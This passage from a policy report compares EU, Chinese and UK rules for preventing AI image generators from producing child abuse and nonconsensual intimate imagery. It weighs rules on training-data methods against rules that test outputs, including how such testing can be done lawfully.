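Users break the law only if they use a system in order to make the banned material, so accidental results don't count. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans. The European Commission says fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The rules can also apply to providers outside the EU that offer their systems there, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, an international network of abuse-reporting hotlines.

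These bans cover two of the most serious harmful combinations, regardless of how the generator learned the individual concepts, but they cover almost nothing in TwoHamsters. For example, a suggestive picture of a banana and milk doesn't show anyone's intimate parts, and the ban on intimate images excludes cartoonish pictures, even of real people.

A separate revision of the EU's directive on child sexual abuse would require member states to make it a crime to design or adapt AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. INHOPE reports that negotiators reached a provisional agreement in June 2026, but that the revision still needed formal adoption at the start of December.

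### Records in the EU code and numerical limits in China

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, relies more on documentation. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they meet the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which can include large image generators. Signatories describe how they looked for unsuitable training data, such as child abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images, but the code sets no limit on how much they may miss.

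The code's safety chapter applies only to models that pose a "systemic risk", which are generally the most capable ones. It requires companies to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. A company might also examine risks from illegal images, but the code contains no specific test for harmful combinations of harmless concepts.

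China sets numerical limits for both the training data and the output. Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued security requirements in February 2024 for generative AI services offered to the public in China. A recommended national standard with the same general approach took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a provider may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or harmful. The provider must also check samples of the training data:

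- People review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 98% must be acceptable.
- Automatic tools check at least 10% of the data, and again at least 98% must be acceptable.

To test output, the provider draws at least 1,000 prompts from a larger bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the results must be acceptable. The system must also refuse at least 95% of a set of prompts it should refuse and, to limit excessive blocking, no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The provider submits the assessment results when it registers a service with the authorities.

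These numbers make compliance easy to check, but they are lenient for the most serious harms. A 98% pass rate would allow 20 million unacceptable pictures in a dataset of a billion. If Chinese assessors used the same definition of unsafe as Friedrich and colleagues, the study's original dataset, with 1.2% unsafe images, would pass without any filtering. A provider could also pass the output test with 100 unacceptable results out of 1,000. Laws against particular kinds of content still apply even if a provider passes the tests.

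China's requirements cover a wider range of harms than the EU's bans do. Their list of risks includes discrimination based on ethnicity and religious belief, so a picture of a mosque with a pig could fail the output test, but only if the provider included a suitable prompt and the reviewer recognised the insult. Nothing requires providers to test pairs of harmless concepts systematically.

### UK law on making and testing generators

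The UK's Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of it took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 72, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for creating child sexual abuse images. The official text from August 2026 marks the section as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

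This offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for. It clearly covers a model fine-tuned to produce abuse images. Unlike the EU ban, it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose generator that can produce them because its filter is weak. The UK also has new offences for tools that create fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences.

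The UK has also planned a way to test models lawfully. According to a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, without continuous testing, developers cannot tell when safeguards fail or whether their fixes work. The bill already let ministers authorise tests related to abuse-image generators. In November 2025, the government proposed a wider power to create legal defences for authorised testers. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explains that this power would also cover extreme pornography and nonconsensual intimate images.

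According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers could designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that testers could assess models before release, though some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The Act doesn't automatically allow every developer to test, because testing depends on regulations and official authorisation. A company would need to confirm that the regulations are in force and cover its staff before attempting to generate anything illegal.

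UK rules may eventually cover more kinds of images. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on emerging forms of degrading and misogynistic behaviour online in its *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026). The consultation creates no new duty for developers.

### The case for auditing methods

Method-based rules are easier to follow and enforce. A developer can record which classifier and threshold it used, how many images the classifier removed, and how many it missed in a labelled sample. An auditor can repeat the check without generating any images. Small companies also know what they have to do before they spend money on training.

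Removing illegal images from training data is also worthwhile because photographs of real abuse show real victims. A strict duty to remove them makes sense even if the model could still generate similar images from lawful pictures.

A developer can keep perfect records and still produce an unsafe model. Suppose a law required developers to remove 90% of the pictures of children from any dataset containing adult sexual material. The detector that Creţu and colleagues used on general web pictures would meet that standard, even though it gave limited protection. A developer might also delete far more data than necessary, because the rule would measure deletions but not lost abilities. Thorn acknowledges that excessive cleaning can make a model worse at unrelated tasks.

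A fixed method can also become outdated. A law that required data filtering might give developers less reason to invest in a safer text encoder, even though such an encoder lowered the unsafe rate more than filtering did in experiments by Friedrich and colleagues.

### The case for testing results

In principle, result-based rules handle harmful combinations better, because they apply to the finished picture regardless of whether each part was lawful. They also let developers choose the best available defence and change it later.

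Such a rule works only if someone can measure the result, but any test that gets a model to produce abuse imagery creates an illegal picture. Thorn advises developers to consult lawyers before running such tests and warns that reviewing the material can cause long-term trauma.

EU law removes only part of this problem. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act generally doesn't apply to testing before a product's release. Other EU law still applies, and national criminal law can too. After release, a tester who deliberately tries to generate abuse imagery is using the system for a banned purpose. EU law allows this only where national law provides a "without right" defence, which can include testing whether a system complies with the ban. A company may therefore be able to run a test in one member state but not in another.

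Testing for nonconsensual images of adults is easier, because the ban doesn't apply when the person shown has given explicit consent. A developer could recruit adult volunteers who agree to the exact test and check whether the system would produce intimate pictures of them from ordinary photographs. The developer would still have to follow privacy law and store the results securely, and couldn't run such a test with children.

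As an alternative, Thorn suggests testing the parts separately. The developer checks whether the model can draw children, whether it can draw adult sexual content and how well it combines concepts in general. A model that does all three well may also be able to produce abuse imagery. The results are a useful warning, but they can't show whether a defence against the combination works. Logic-oriented alignment would leave both drawing abilities intact, so a model with a perfect defence of this kind would still look dangerous in these tests.

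Developers can test a prompt filter without creating any pictures by disconnecting it from the generator. This shows which requests the filter would block, but not what the generator would draw if a request got through. Developers can test the generator itself with harmless substitutes for the banned content, but only authorised testing can directly measure whether it produces that content. A strict rule based on results therefore needs a lawful and secure way to carry out such testing.

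For abuse imagery, rules on training data and rules on outputs work best together. A duty to remove illegal training images can be strict because nobody has a good reason to train on them. A duty on outputs can cover images that the model assembles from lawful parts, with authorised testers checking a sample of systems. The EU ban comes close to this, but it doesn't require data cleaning and it relies on national law to permit the tests.

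Both kinds of legal duty are less suited to harms that come from a picture's meaning. A method-based rule would make developers remove concepts that people need, while a result-based rule would require distinguishing an insulting picture from a museum display or a news illustration. Developers can still adopt the useful parts of both voluntarily by publishing a list of the combinations they restrict, testing them lawfully and reporting how often they block harmless pictures of the same concepts.
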